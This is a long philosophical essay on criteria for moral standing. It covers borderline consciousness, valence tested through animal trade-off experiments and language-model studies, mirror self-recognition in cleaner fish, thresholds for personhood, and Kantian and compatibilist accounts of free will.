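Perhaps no existing theory is right, but some future theory will draw a sharp line between being conscious and not being conscious. Imagine a surgeon who removes all of the roughly 86 billion neurons in an awake patient's brain, one by one. The patient is conscious at the start and not at the end. If the patient is either conscious or not at every stage, there must be one neuron whose removal ends consciousness altogether.

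The patient's experience could fade gradually without becoming a borderline case of consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2021) explains that someone who is drowsy and confused is definitely having a drowsy and confused experience. In a borderline case, it would be unsettled whether there was any experience at all.

The philosopher Michael Antony argued in 2008 that our concept of consciousness does not allow for such cases. We can picture a man who is borderline bald and see why he is hard to classify. When we try to picture borderline consciousness, we imagine something faint, such as a dim glow, and a dim glow is an experience. Jonathan Simon reached the same conclusion in 2017 by a longer argument:

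1. For any borderline case of a term, there is a description that would show a competent speaker why the case is borderline, as a count of the man's hairs does for "bald".
2. However much physical detail we have about a creature, we can still conceive of it as having no experience at all.
3. So no physical description can show anyone why a creature is borderline conscious.
4. So there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

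Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline Consciousness*, defends the opposite view, that consciousness has borderline cases, by eliminating the alternatives. These are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp boundary somewhere along the apparent continuum between conscious and unconscious systems. He thinks we should reject all three if consciousness is a natural phenomenon that depends on complicated physical processes. Brains differ from each other in many small ways, and it would be astonishing if one neuron made the difference between some experience and none.

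A steep change can still have intermediate stages. A supporter of sharp boundaries might point to water, which freezes abruptly as it cools, and supporters of the workspace theory describe something similar when they speak of information "igniting" a brain-wide network. However, Schwitzgebel notes in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that information could reach only some downstream processes, or ignite the workspace only partly.

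Schwitzgebel (2021), in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, replies that arguments like Antony's require something impossible. He says that people who try to imagine what a borderline state is like are looking for a definite experience, and a state with a definite experience would not be borderline. We should therefore expect them to fail whether or not borderline states exist. This reply is convincing against Antony but less effective against Simon, who asks only for a description that makes the case intelligible. To resist Simon, one has to deny his first premise, or say that our ability to conceive of a creature without experience is evidence about our concepts and not about the creature.

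David Papineau takes roughly the second view. He thinks we learned the concept of consciousness from our own case, and that the concept doesn't settle how it applies to creatures with very different brains. Schwitzgebel (2021) recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* that Tye used to agree that consciousness is vague. But Tye argues in *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021) that an essential element of consciousness is sharp. Since he cannot see how anything sharp could have emerged gradually from matter, he concludes that this element was in matter all along.

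Tye's change of mind shows how much someone may have to give up to hold the sharp view. Antony himself argued that if consciousness is sharp, it cannot be identical to any ordinary complex physical or functional property, because those properties have borderline cases. So a binary criterion in physical terms faces a problem on either view. If consciousness is vague, the criterion gives no result for some systems, and if it is sharp, most of the physical properties scientists have proposed cannot be identical to it. A condition such as "Φ is greater than 0" is sharp and physical, but a pair of switches meets it.

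### Which property the word picks out

François Kammerer thinks the problem with consciousness goes deeper than borderline cases. In *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), he starts from materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of material processes. Pain does not seem like a material process when we attend to it. If materialism is true, he says, introspection misleads us, and consciousness either does not exist or is very different from how it seems.

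Suppose consciousness exists. Nothing in the brain fits our introspective picture of it, so that picture cannot determine which physical property the word "consciousness" refers to. Kammerer thinks the word must instead refer to whatever usually accompanies our introspective judgements. In humans, several things accompany them. When a person judges that they are in pain, information about an injury spreads through their brain, part of the brain monitors that information, and particular kinds of neurons fire in particular patterns.

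In humans these properties occur together, but other animals may have some without the others. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an octopus might have much broadcasting within its central brain, less between the brain and the arms, and no monitoring of the human kind. We could know all this completely and still have to decide whether to call the animal conscious. Kammerer regards this as a choice about how to use a word. He concludes that consciousness cannot determine moral standing, because whether we may hurt an octopus should not depend on such a choice.

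Leonard Dung replied in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024) that materialists have to accept only limited indeterminacy. Humans have all the properties that "sentience" might refer to and stones have none, so the word clearly applies to humans and not to stones. Dung thinks that moral standing can also be indeterminate in the remaining cases. He adds that introspection could mislead us about what pain is made of but not about whether it is bad. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that heat is molecular motion can still be right that a stove is too hot to touch.

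Dung's reply works for someone content to leave octopuses or snails undecided, but it does not help Oesterheld, who wants a value for every structure in a physical world. Kammerer himself proposes that an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, and that we can define wanting by its function. But he also thinks that wanting comes in many degrees, perhaps beginning with bacteria, so a yes-or-no definition of wanting would have borderline cases too. That gives him a reason to prefer a graded criterion.

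### Amounts of consciousness

Φ is already a graded criterion, since it gives an amount, but it is unclear what the amount means. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* asks whether a system with ten times the Φ would have ten times as many experiences or experience them ten times as intensely, and concludes that the theory's supporters cannot mean either. If a large grid has more consciousness than a person but its experiences are neither more numerous nor more intense, we have no idea why it should matter more morally.

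Douglas Hofstadter proposed a less formal scale in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). His unit is the huneker, named after the music critic James Huneker, who warned "small-souled" pianists against playing a difficult Chopin study. A typical adult human has 100 hunekers, a dog has fewer and a mosquito has almost none. The number depends on how richly a creature can represent the world and especially itself. Hofstadter offers no way to measure this, so the numbers are his opinions about animals.

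Many scientists doubt that a single scale of consciousness would be enough. Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton suggested in 2020 that researchers describe each species by a profile with five dimensions: how much detail its senses take in, how rich its pleasant and unpleasant experiences are, how unified its experience is at a moment, how far its experience connects over time, and how well it distinguishes itself from everything else. One species could have sharper vision than another but a narrower range of feelings. To say which is more conscious overall, we would have to decide how much each dimension counts, and the biological facts don't determine that. A sentientist has a reason to care most about the second dimension, the one that concerns suffering.

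Scales of this kind can still require a threshold. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes a partial gradualism, on which a creature is either on the scale or not, and differences of degree exist only among creatures that are on it. He is inclined to think instead that what is obvious in octopuses, crabs and mammals exists in fainter forms in many other animals, with no definite point at which it begins.

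### Defining suffering by what it makes a system do

Suffering requires valence as well as consciousness, and valence may be easier to define. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) argues that we can study valence without settling questions about consciousness. Sharks, for example, lack the several types of cone cell that animals need to tell colours apart, so we can be confident that they do not experience colour, even if we have no idea whether they experience anything. Similarly, we can conclude that an animal or machine does not suffer if it has no states that would feel good or bad were it conscious.

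The usual functional definition of valence relies on motivation. A state has negative valence if, other things being equal, the system acts to end it, learns to avoid whatever leads to it, and will give up other things it seeks in order to do so. Positive valence is the reverse. The more a system will give up to escape a state, the more negative the state is. By this measure, a headache that someone would pay £50 to end is worse than one she would pay £5 to end, provided money is worth the same to her both times.

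Some people think it makes no sense to speak of valence without consciousness. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms asks how anyone could have a feeling without feeling it. McClelland answers that his own argument needs only states that would be pleasant or unpleasant if they were conscious. Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge (2004) describe experiments that suggest such states exist. Thirsty people were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those shown angry faces, but the two groups reported no difference in how they felt.

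### Hermit crabs and bumblebees

Researchers use motivational trade-offs to test for pain in animals that cannot describe it. A simple reflex produces the same response to the same injury every time. If an animal tolerates more harm when escaping it would mean losing more, it must be comparing the harm with something else.

Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel carried out a well-known test of this kind in 2009. Hermit crabs live in empty sea snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. Elwood and Appel put crabs in either a preferred or a less preferred species of shell and gave some of them small electric shocks. Only shocked crabs came out, and fewer came out of the preferred species of shell. Most of the crabs stayed inside at this level of shock. When the researchers then offered these crabs a new shell, those that had been shocked were more likely to move into it than those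 that had not. They also approached it faster and spent less time inspecting it.

Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bumblebees choose between colour-marked feeders of sugar solution, some unheated and others heated to 55°C, which is hot enough to be harmful. The heated feeders contained 40 per cent sugar, and the unheated ones contained between 10 and 40 per cent, depending on the group. When both kinds contained 40 per cent, the bees avoided the heated feeders. The weaker the solution in the unheated feeders, the more the bees drank from the heated ones.

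We can express the choice as a comparison. Let v(s) be the value to a bee of a solution with s per cent sugar, and let h be the cost of the heat. The hot feeder is the better choice when

v(40) − h > v(s)

The bees avoided the hot feeders when the sugar was equal, so h is greater than zero. They avoided them less when the sugar elsewhere was weaker, so h is finite, and the bees weigh heat against food. They also used the colours to decide, which means they were relying on memories of earlier visits, so the trade-off must have taken place in the brain and not only in the nerves of the feet.

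Godfrey-Smith once suspected that insects might see and smell without being able to feel pain. He now thinks the bumblebee result and other work from the same laboratory provide decent evidence that insects have experiences, but he warns that this evidence is not decisive and does not extend to all insects. Snails stay generally more sensitive for some time after an electric shock, in a way that resembles an anxious mood, but this evidence calls for similar caution.

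These experiments show that an animal has valence in the functional sense, but not that it feels anything, because a very simple device could do much the same. A single artificial neuron could receive a positive signal from a shock sensor and a negative signal from a sensor of shell quality, and fire when the total passed a threshold. A device that left its shell when the neuron fired would leave poor shells sooner than good ones, as the crabs did. Matching the bees would also require some memory for colours, which a small program could provide. Trade-offs are still good evidence of feeling in bees and crabs because these animals are related to creatures that certainly feel pain, but a universal definition cannot rely on kinship.

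### The same tests on language models

Geoff Keeling and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on language models, which lack that kinship. They told several models to win as many points as possible in a simple game, where some options carried a penalty described as pain or a reward described as pleasure. Some of the models gave up points once the described pain was severe enough, which resembles the bees' behaviour.

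But the models received only words about pain. They had learned from a great deal of human writing, in which people routinely give things up to avoid severe pain. A system that continues such writing well will produce the same pattern whether or not any of its internal states have valence. This explanation doesn't apply to bees, which don't learn from human writing.

More recent studies use behaviour that does not depend on a stipulated pain. Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to leave conversations and recorded which kinds they left. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found what they call functional emotions, which they distinguish from feelings. McClelland considers this research worth pursuing, but warns that a model might be playing a character with certain preferences while having different preferences or none.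 It is also unclear whether a system without a body can have valence, since bodily changes seem central to emotions such as joy and anger in animals.

Looking inside the model is more promising, because it can reveal a state that affects many kinds of behaviour and does not merely produce talk about pain. Even so, it could establish valence only in the functional sense.

### How far the graded versions depend on goals

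The fourth step of Oesterheld's argument linked graded versions of the usual criteria to goal-directed behaviour. The link is close for suffering because, on the functional definition, a suffering system has the goal of ending a negative state, and how bad the state is depends on how much the system will give up to end it.

A rare condition called pain asymbolia gives some support to this definition. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who had developed it after brain damage that in every case affected the insula. People with asymbolia can recognise a painful stimulus and say that it hurts, but they do not pull away, and some smile or laugh. Most philosophers who discuss them conclude that they feel pain but do not suffer from it. If that is right, the sensation alone does not make ordinary pain bad. These patients lack the urge to make the pain stop, or perhaps,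 as the philosopher Colin Klein has argued, a more general concern for their own bodies.

The cases do not show that pain is bad because of the urge. The patients have lost both the unpleasantness and the motivation, and pain may normally motivate us because it is unpleasant. Other evidence suggests that feeling and motivation can occur separately. Chalmers cites research by Berridge that distinguishes "wanting" from "liking" and assigns them to different brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all of the brain chemical dopamine will not seek food, yet they make the same facial movements of enjoyment as other rats when researchers put sugar in their mouths. Measuring only what these rats would work for would miss their pleasure. A severely depressed person who has stopped trying to change anything may also be suffering a great deal.

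Consciousness in general has a much weaker connection with goals. Godfrey-Smith thinks that animals developed a point of view on the world as they evolved into agents, but that agency extends somewhat further than sentience. Hofstadter introduces his theory with the float in a toilet cistern, which behaves as if it wanted the water to reach a certain level, but his scale mainly measures how richly a creature represents itself. Birch and colleagues propose five dimensions of consciousness, and only the one for pleasant and unpleasant experience is obviously linked to goals.

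Φ is a clear counterexample, because it is defined without reference to goals and varies independently of them. Pruss's motionless grid pursues nothing and can have a higher Φ than any animal. Doerig and colleagues also point out that, for any network with loops, engineers could in principle build one without loops that matches its responses to every input as closely as they like. If the original guided a robot around obstacles to its charger, the replacement would do so equally well. But a network without loops always has a Φ of 0, so the two robots would be equally goal-directed and, according to the theory, only one would be conscious. Supporters of the theory accept this, and some have defended it in print by arguing that consciousness need not show in behaviour.

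Oesterheld's fourth step is therefore much stronger for suffering than for consciousness, but even for suffering it leaves a disagreement about why goals are relevant. A preference utilitarian can say that landing on the hot feeder is bad for the bee because the bee is trying to avoid heat, whereas Bentham could treat the bee's efforts only as evidence that the heat hurts.

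## Self-consciousness and personhood

A bee that avoids a hot feeder probably has no idea of itself as an individual that will still exist next week. Many philosophers call a being that has such an idea a person, and they think having it matters morally, especially to how wrong it is to kill that being. An intelligent Martian would be a person in this sense, but a newborn baby might not be.

Self-consciousness here means awareness of oneself as oneself, which is more than phenomenal consciousness. A dog with a sore paw may feel the pain without thinking about who is feeling it.

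Some philosophers hold that only persons have any moral standing. More often, philosophers use personhood to mark a higher kind of standing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls full moral status. Nobody may kill a being with full moral status just to save several others like it. Such beings also have a strong claim to fair treatment, whereas a farmer need not divide food fairly between his cows and chickens.

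### What makes someone a person

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer described a person as a being that is aware of itself as a distinct individual with a past and a future. Such a being can want to finish a book or see its children grow up, and killing it frustrates those wants. A being that lives from moment to moment can suffer, but it has no plans that death would interrupt.

Mary Anne Warren, writing about abortion in 1973, listed five traits that are central to personhood:

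- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain;
- the ability to reason and solve new problems;
- activity that the being itself motivates;
- the ability to communicate about indefinitely many topics;
- a concept of itself.

Warren thought that consciousness and reasoning alone might be enough for personhood, and insisted only that a being with none of the five traits is certainly not a person.

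Harry Frankfurt proposed a different criterion in 1971. He thought that persons have desires about their desires, and care which desires they act on. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want not to want it. A hungry dog, as far as we know, never wishes that its appetite were weaker. Frankfurt called beings that do not care which desires move them to act "wantons", and counted all nonhuman animals and very young children among them.

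Daniel Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) gives six conditions for being a person. A person is rational, has beliefs and desires, and is treated by others as having them. It can treat others the same way in return, which requires beliefs about their beliefs. It can also use language and is self-conscious. Dennett described these conditions as an ideal that real beings only approximate, and said that any cutoff for counting as a person would be arbitrary.

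All these traits seem to come in degrees. Adults save for retirement, while a four-year-old looks forward to her birthday. Caroline Raby and colleagues reported in 2007 that scrub jays stored more food in a compartment where they had gone without breakfast, which looks like planning for the next morning.

Simple machines also have thin versions of some of the traits. A robot vacuum cleaner may keep a map that includes its own position, and return to its charger before the battery runs out. A phone in battery-saving mode stops checking for messages under a rule about which of its goals to pursue when power is low. This rule is a very thin version of a desire about desires, but it is hard to say exactly what it lacks.

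Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, credit the best AI systems with good reasoning and thorough planning, but they do not believe that any current system is a person.

### Fish in front of a mirror

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the best-known test of self-consciousness in 1970. An experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body where the animal can see it only in a mirror. If the animal then touches the mark on its own body, it has presumably recognised itself in the mirror. Chimpanzees often pass, but most other species fail. About 65 per cent of human infants pass by the age of 18 months.

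Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave the mark test to cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish. They first kept ten wrasse with a mirror for two weeks. Seven attacked their reflections at first, but over the next few days they attacked less and began to behave oddly in front of the mirror, such as by swimming upside down, perhaps to check whether the reflection moved when they did.

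The researchers then injected a little gel under the skin of the fish. Four received it in the throat, which a wrasse cannot see without a mirror. Many fish species scrape themselves against sand or rock to remove parasites. When the gel was brown and the mirror was uncovered, three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in total. None did so when the gel was transparent, or when it was brown but the mirror was covered.

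de Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, objected that the injection probably hurt or itched. Rhesus monkeys normally fail the test, but monkeys with an implant in their heads use a mirror to groom around it. Feeling something and seeing it at the same moment may help an animal to connect the reflection with its own body. He concluded that the fish were at the level of monkeys and not of apes.

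Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, tested 14 new wrasse. All of them passed, which made 17 out of 18 overall, compared with about 40 per cent of the chimpanzees that researchers have tested. They also tried to exclude other explanations:

- They injected six fish more deeply, so that the mark would irritate them. These fish scraped about equally often with and without a mirror. Since fish with the usual mark scraped only with a mirror, the usual mark probably did not irritate them.
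- They let marked fish see each other through glass. None of the six scraped its throat, so seeing a spot on another fish was not enough.
- They gave six fish blue, green and brown marks at different times. All six scraped at the brown mark, which looks like a parasite, and none at the blue or green.
- They marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Five scraped their throats within two hours, though less often than experienced fish did.

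This last result is hard to interpret. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar one, with six of nine fish scraping within two hours. The researchers concluded that wrasse have a sense of self before they first see a mirror, but a sceptic could take this speed as evidence that scraping doesn't require self-recognition.

The best evidence against the sceptic comes from photographs. A fish might pass the mirror test just by noticing that the reflection moves when it does, but a photograph does not move. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues found that wrasse that had passed the test became less aggressive towards photographs of themselves and towards pictures of their own face on a stranger's body, but kept attacking pictures of strangers (*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, 2023). Kohda,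 Sogawa and Bshary report that unmarked fish also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown spot painted on (*On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, 2025). This is difficult to explain unless the fish remember what their own faces look like.

Remembering one's face is still much less than Singer's criterion requires. Gallup came to think that animals that pass the mirror test also understand other minds and can reflect on their own death. Kohda and colleagues reject that inference and suggest that a mental image of oneself is a basic ability that more advanced abilities may depend on.

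Researchers also disagree about whether the mirror test reveals something that an animal either has or lacks. Gallup thought that self-awareness appeared once, in an ancestor of the great apes. De Waal thinks it builds up in layers, like an onion, and points out that every animal needs some sense of itself. A monkey has to know whether a branch will carry its weight. Kohda and colleagues doubt that mirror results can be used to rank species by self-awareness, because many animals may fail for other reasons. Gorillas, for example, tend not to look at each other's faces, and the wrasse would have failed if the experimenters had used only green marks.

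De Waal is probably right that self-awareness comes in degrees, but the mirror test cannot measure them. The same fish passes or fails depending on the colour of the mark, so the yes-or-no result is weak evidence about whether the underlying ability is also yes-or-no.

### The threshold problem

If the traits of persons come in degrees, a yes-or-no criterion of personhood needs a cut-off. The philosopher Richard Arneson argued in 1999 that it is not at all clear how to set one without being arbitrary. Oesterheld cites him on the difficulty of defining personhood.

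*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* gives an example in which the relevant mental capacities are scored from 0 to 10. A dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10, and personhood starts at 5. Nothing important seems to happen at 5 that does not also happen at 4.9. It is also odd that the two points between the dolphin and the child make a difference to personhood when the four points between the child and the adult make none.

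We could drop the cut-off and let moral standing rise with capacity, but then adults would count for more than children, and quick-witted adults for more than slow ones, which hardly anyone accepts. We could instead give equal standing to everyone with any trace of the capacity. But then we would have to count as our equal a being Arneson imagines, which sets itself a goal only three times in its life, once every ten years, and whose goal is always to have lunch now.

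Most people believe that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status and that most animals do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that no existing theory fully explains how both beliefs can be true.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared moral personality to being inside a circle. Points inside a circle are at different distances from the centre, but they are all equally inside. Rawls called this kind of property a "range property". On his view, people have moral personality if they have at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what is worth pursuing in life, and differences above that minimum do not matter.

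This shows that beings who differ in capacity can still be equal in some respect, but not where to draw the circle or why being inside it should matter more than the distance from the centre. Some sharp boundaries on a scale are not arbitrary. Water freezes at 0°C because of how its molecules behave, whereas an exam has a pass mark because the examiners chose one. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that no law of nature sets a boundary for personhood, and that leaving it to convention could justify excluding disabled people or children.

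Rawls also counted capacities that a being has yet to develop. His criterion therefore includes infants, but it again raises the question of how remote a capacity can be and still count.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar apply Rawls's criterion to AI. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling, as Kagan has argued about agency more generally. They add that a person must have these capacities over a whole life, so a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might be sentient without being a person.

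In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Ian Carter gave a reason to ignore differences above the minimum. He argued that respecting people involves refusing to look inside them and assess how well they think. A government that gave extra votes to its cleverest citizens would insult everyone else, even if it had measured cleverness correctly. This is a good argument against ranking people who already qualify, but someone has to look inside to find out who qualifies. Applying a universal physical definition requires this, because the definition's only input is a description of what is inside.

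Carter and several others also say that the cut-off is merely vague, like the line between children and adults. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* replies that a vague area has edges too, and that two almost identical beings could fall on opposite sides of one. This is not very convincing, because the edges could also be vague. Its better reply is that vagueness is harmless when parents tell children to come home at dark, but much more depends on who is a person. Even if there is no exact line, we need a reason to treat beings just below the vague area so much worse than beings just above it.

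The paper's own solution, the moderate discontinuity view, keeps an arbitrary cut-off but makes it matter less. Crossing the cut-off can raise a being's standing only moderately, so any large difference in standing must come mainly from a large distance on the scale. A defender of a sharp jump might give the dolphin a standing of 4 and the child 10. On the moderate view, the child's standing is at most moderately higher than the dolphin's.

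If the child and the adult are equals, the adult's standing is also at most moderately higher than the dolphin's. So anyone who holds this view and thinks all persons are equal must give up the idea that persons matter far more than every other animal. The paper accepts this consequence and concludes that minor human benefits such as entertainment cannot justify harming dolphins or apes.

The view accounts well for the jump in moral standing at the cut-off, but less well for equal standing above it. A mouse and a dolphin may be about as far apart on the scale as a child and an adult, and we still need to know why the distance affects moral standing only in the first pair.

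Kagan proposes a few levels of status as a practical compromise. He thinks that standing varies with mental capacities and that any sharp cut-off would be unjustified. But people cannot reliably measure each individual's capacities, so he puts ordinary adults together at the top level. The lines between levels are arbitrary but harmless, like those between tax bands. The drawback is that human equality becomes a useful simplification. If someone invented a cheap and accurate test of mental capacity, Kagan would have less reason to ignore the differences between people.

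Singer avoids most of the problem, because he gives equally strong interests equal weight whether or not they belong to persons. Personhood still matters for killing, because a being with plans has more to lose, but plans come in degrees and so does the loss, so he needs no cut-off. This is the simplest of the replies and fits best with adding up interests. But it implies that killing a newborn is less wrong than killing an adult, because a newborn has no plans and so fewer wants are frustrated. Many people find this intolerable. Singer also still needs a criterion of sentience to determine who has interests.

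### A test that may err in one direction only

We can sometimes manage without an exact definition of personhood when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, described such a case in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). An AI that tries to predict people might model them in such detail that the models are themselves people, and deleting one could then amount to killing someone.

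Yudkowsky's solution was a test that returns either "don't know" or "definitely not a person". It may return "don't know" for many things that are not people, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for someone who is. The AI would run only the models that the test had cleared. According to the discussion site LessWrong, one trustworthy test of this kind is enough to clear a program, even if other tests return "don't know". Warren's claim that a being with none of her five traits is not a person can likewise only rule out personhood, not establish it.

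A test that always returned "don't know" would never clear a program that was a person, but it would be useless. A useful test has to clear some complicated programs that model humans well enough, and these are the hardest to judge. A reader, butnaru, added that the test must not run a detailed model of a person to find out what the model is, because running it would already create the person.

Even apparently easy cases, such as a system whose state never changes, depend on a theory of consciousness. *[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates* says that a rule for clearing systems must recognise every conscious mind, and integrated information theory attributes consciousness to some motionless grids of logic gates. We would have to be sure that the theory was wrong before clearing those grids.

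This approach works best when caution requires little sacrifice, as when an AI can use a cruder model instead. It is less helpful with animals that already exist, since many of them would fall under "don't know" and we would still have to decide how to treat them. It also doesn't give Oesterheld the amounts he needs for his sum.

### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues suggest that searching for a definition of personhood is a mistake. They treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society assigns, not as a property that a being has in itself. One of their examples is a ship, which has obligations to others because a court can hold it liable for damage when its owners are out of reach. Another is a river that is a legal person, such as the Whanganui in New Zealand, to which others have obligations.

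Leibo and colleagues propose separating the obligations that come with personhood and combining them as needed for different AI systems. A system would also need something like an address, such as an entry in a register, so that others could identify it and hold it to account. One practical advantage is that a court could hold an AI agent with no owner answerable for the harm it causes without first deciding whether it is conscious.

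If personhood depends entirely on what a society decides, a society that counts slaves as property is not mistaken about who is a person. Most of us think it is mistaken, and that the slaves had a claim on others before anyone recognised it. Leibo and colleagues could reply that we can still criticise some decisions as cruel. But calling a decision cruel already assumes that its victims matter for their own sake. Leibo and colleagues' account is therefore a reasonable proposal for law, but it cannot replace a criterion of moral standing.

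### How much of personhood is about goals

Graded versions of personhood depend heavily on goals. A graded version of Singer's criterion would measure how far into the future a being's goals extend and how much of its life they organise. Frankfurt's desires about desires are goals concerning which goals to act on. Rawls's conception of the good consists largely of a person's aims in life, and Warren's self-motivated activity is by definition close to goal-directed behaviour.

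Self-recognition is an exception. The experiments on wrasse could detect it only because the fish had the goal of getting rid of parasites, but a fish could remember its own face without ever using that knowledge. A person's standing also does not seem to fall when she makes fewer plans. Someone who retires, gives up her ambitions and spends her days in the garden is no less a person than before.

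Goal-directed behaviour is also too general to distinguish persons. A guided missile follows its target through evasive turns, but it does not evaluate whether it should. A man who is trying to stop drinking may pursue his next drink less single-mindedly than the missile pursues its target, because he also wants not to want it. A measure of only how effectively each reaches its target would rank the missile higher.

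A preference utilitarian could count the man's wish to be free of the craving as one more preference, but she would then have to decide how much weight to give it against the craving. Frankfurt thought that an addict who fights his craving has made one of the two desires more truly his own, and he used this idea to explain what it means for a person's will to be free.

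## Free will and moral judgement

If a craving overpowers an addict, we may blame him less for taking the drug. It is harder to see why a lack of free will should affect whether other people can wrong him. The idea that it has this effect comes mainly from Kant, who thought that beings matter for their own sake because they can govern themselves.

### Kant's lawmakers

On Kant's account, a rational being can notice its inclinations, ask whether it should act on them, and act only on principles that everyone could follow. Moral laws are laws that such beings make for themselves and each other. In *Fellow Creatures*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2004) compares their community to a constitutional democracy whose citizens all help to make the law. A being that obeys only laws of its own making has what Kant called dignity, so nobody may use it merely as a means. According to the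 Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), Kant said in 1784 lectures that rational beings have this standing because of their freedom, and that reason is only a means.

Kant's theory ties free will closely to moral judgement, and it classes a being that cannot govern itself as a thing. Levine, in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, quotes Kant's remark that a man who shoots a dog too old to work does not fail in any duty to it, "for the dog cannot judge". Kant objected to the shooting only because of what cruelty to animals does to people. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, calls part of this reasoning incoherent because, if a dog is enough like us to be a victim of cruelty, whatever is wrong with cruelty to people is also wrong with cruelty to the dog.

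The standard objection to Kant's criterion is that a newborn cannot judge either. We can blame someone for beating a baby only if he is able to understand the duty not to, but the beating wrongs the baby even if the baby understands nothing. The same seems true of beating a dog.

Korsgaard answers this objection differently for infants and for animals. She says that an infant is a being at an early stage of life, not a separate kind of being, and that a person with dementia is a rational being who can no longer reason well. Standing belongs to the subject of the whole life, so both have it. Animals are a separate kind of being because, as far as she can tell, they never question their instincts. A cat perceives a mouse as something to chase, while a person can also notice her desire and ask whether she should act on it.

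Korsgaard still thinks that moral laws protect the cat. When we pursue our ends, we assume both that we are entitled to make laws through our choices and that our own good is worth pursuing. The second assumption requires only that things can be good or bad for us, which is true of animals too. In a review of her book, Sebo (2019) explains that on this view humans are "active ends", who make the moral law together, and animals are "passive ends", who receive rights under it.

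A stricter Kantian could reply that our good matters only because we have endorsed it on reflection, which no cat can do. But a woman's severe pain is worth stopping whether or not she has reflected on it, so Korsgaard seems to be right. Korsgaard's argument gives animals standing by basing it on having a good of one's own, which she concludes all sentient beings have, rather than on moral judgement. Moral judgement still determines who can have duties.

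Her treatment of infants is also difficult to put in physical terms. We cannot tell from a description of a newborn's brain cells that the brain is an early stage of something rational, or from a description of a damaged brain how it should have worked. We would first have to know what kind of being each brain belongs to, and nobody has a list of kinds for the patterns in the Game of Life.

### The power to do otherwise

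Someone could drop the rest of Kant's theory and propose that all and only beings with free will have moral standing. On one traditional reading, a being acts freely only if it could have acted differently given exactly the same past and laws of nature.

This reading is easy to apply to a cellular automaton. If h(n) is the state of the world at step n, and d is Oesterheld's function for getting from one state to the next, then

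h(n + 1) = d(h(n))

Two histories that agree at step n must therefore agree at every later step. A glider could not have done otherwise, and neither could a mind running on a very large pattern, however carefully it deliberated. So the criterion returns 0 for every structure in every deterministic world.

Oesterheld chose deterministic worlds mainly for simplicity, so we might add chance. Suppose each cell in the Game of Life has a probability of 1 in 1,000 of flipping at every step, regardless of the rule. In a two-by-two block, which would otherwise last for ever, a cell now flips about once in 250 steps. At each step, the block could have done otherwise in the required sense. But nothing about the block controls whether it does, and nobody would say it had acquired a will.

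Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, recalls that the physicist Arthur Eddington welcomed quantum mechanics in 1928 because physics was no longer tied to deterministic laws. Eddington and fellow physicist Arthur Compton later retreated, once it was clear that randomness was not enough for free will. When people who can't decide flip a coin, for example, the coin determines what they do.

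Some philosophers conclude that a free action must be started by the agent itself, and be neither determined by earlier events nor random. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) try to make this idea precise in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new goals, and determining one's own acts. They say debates about free will usually assume the fourth. In their model, a higher level of description has its own laws, which set targets for feedback control of the physical parts.

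They argue that such a system need not violate any physical law. But it is hard to see how this could help in a cellular automaton, because d already fixes the next state of every cell. A higher-level law could summarise what the cells do, perhaps very usefully, but it could not make them do anything else.

### Being hard to predict

Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Wolfram offers a compatibilist explanation based on what he calls computational irreducibility. Astronomers can use a formula to calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without tracing its path day by day. An irreducible system has no such shortcut, so the only way to predict what it will do is to carry out essentially the same computation as the system. Wolfram suspects that brains are irreducible and that this is why human decisions seem free of laws.

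Wolfram illustrates the idea with a cellular automaton whose rule is simple but whose pattern follows no obvious law. An observer might well say that it "just decides" what to do next. This freedom needs no outside randomness. He adds that, in practice, we seem to consider a system free mainly because we cannot readily predict it.

Unpredictability alone is a poor criterion of moral standing, since some unpredictable automata look like television static. On page 1136, which Oesterheld cites, Wolfram also asks for some coherence of action.

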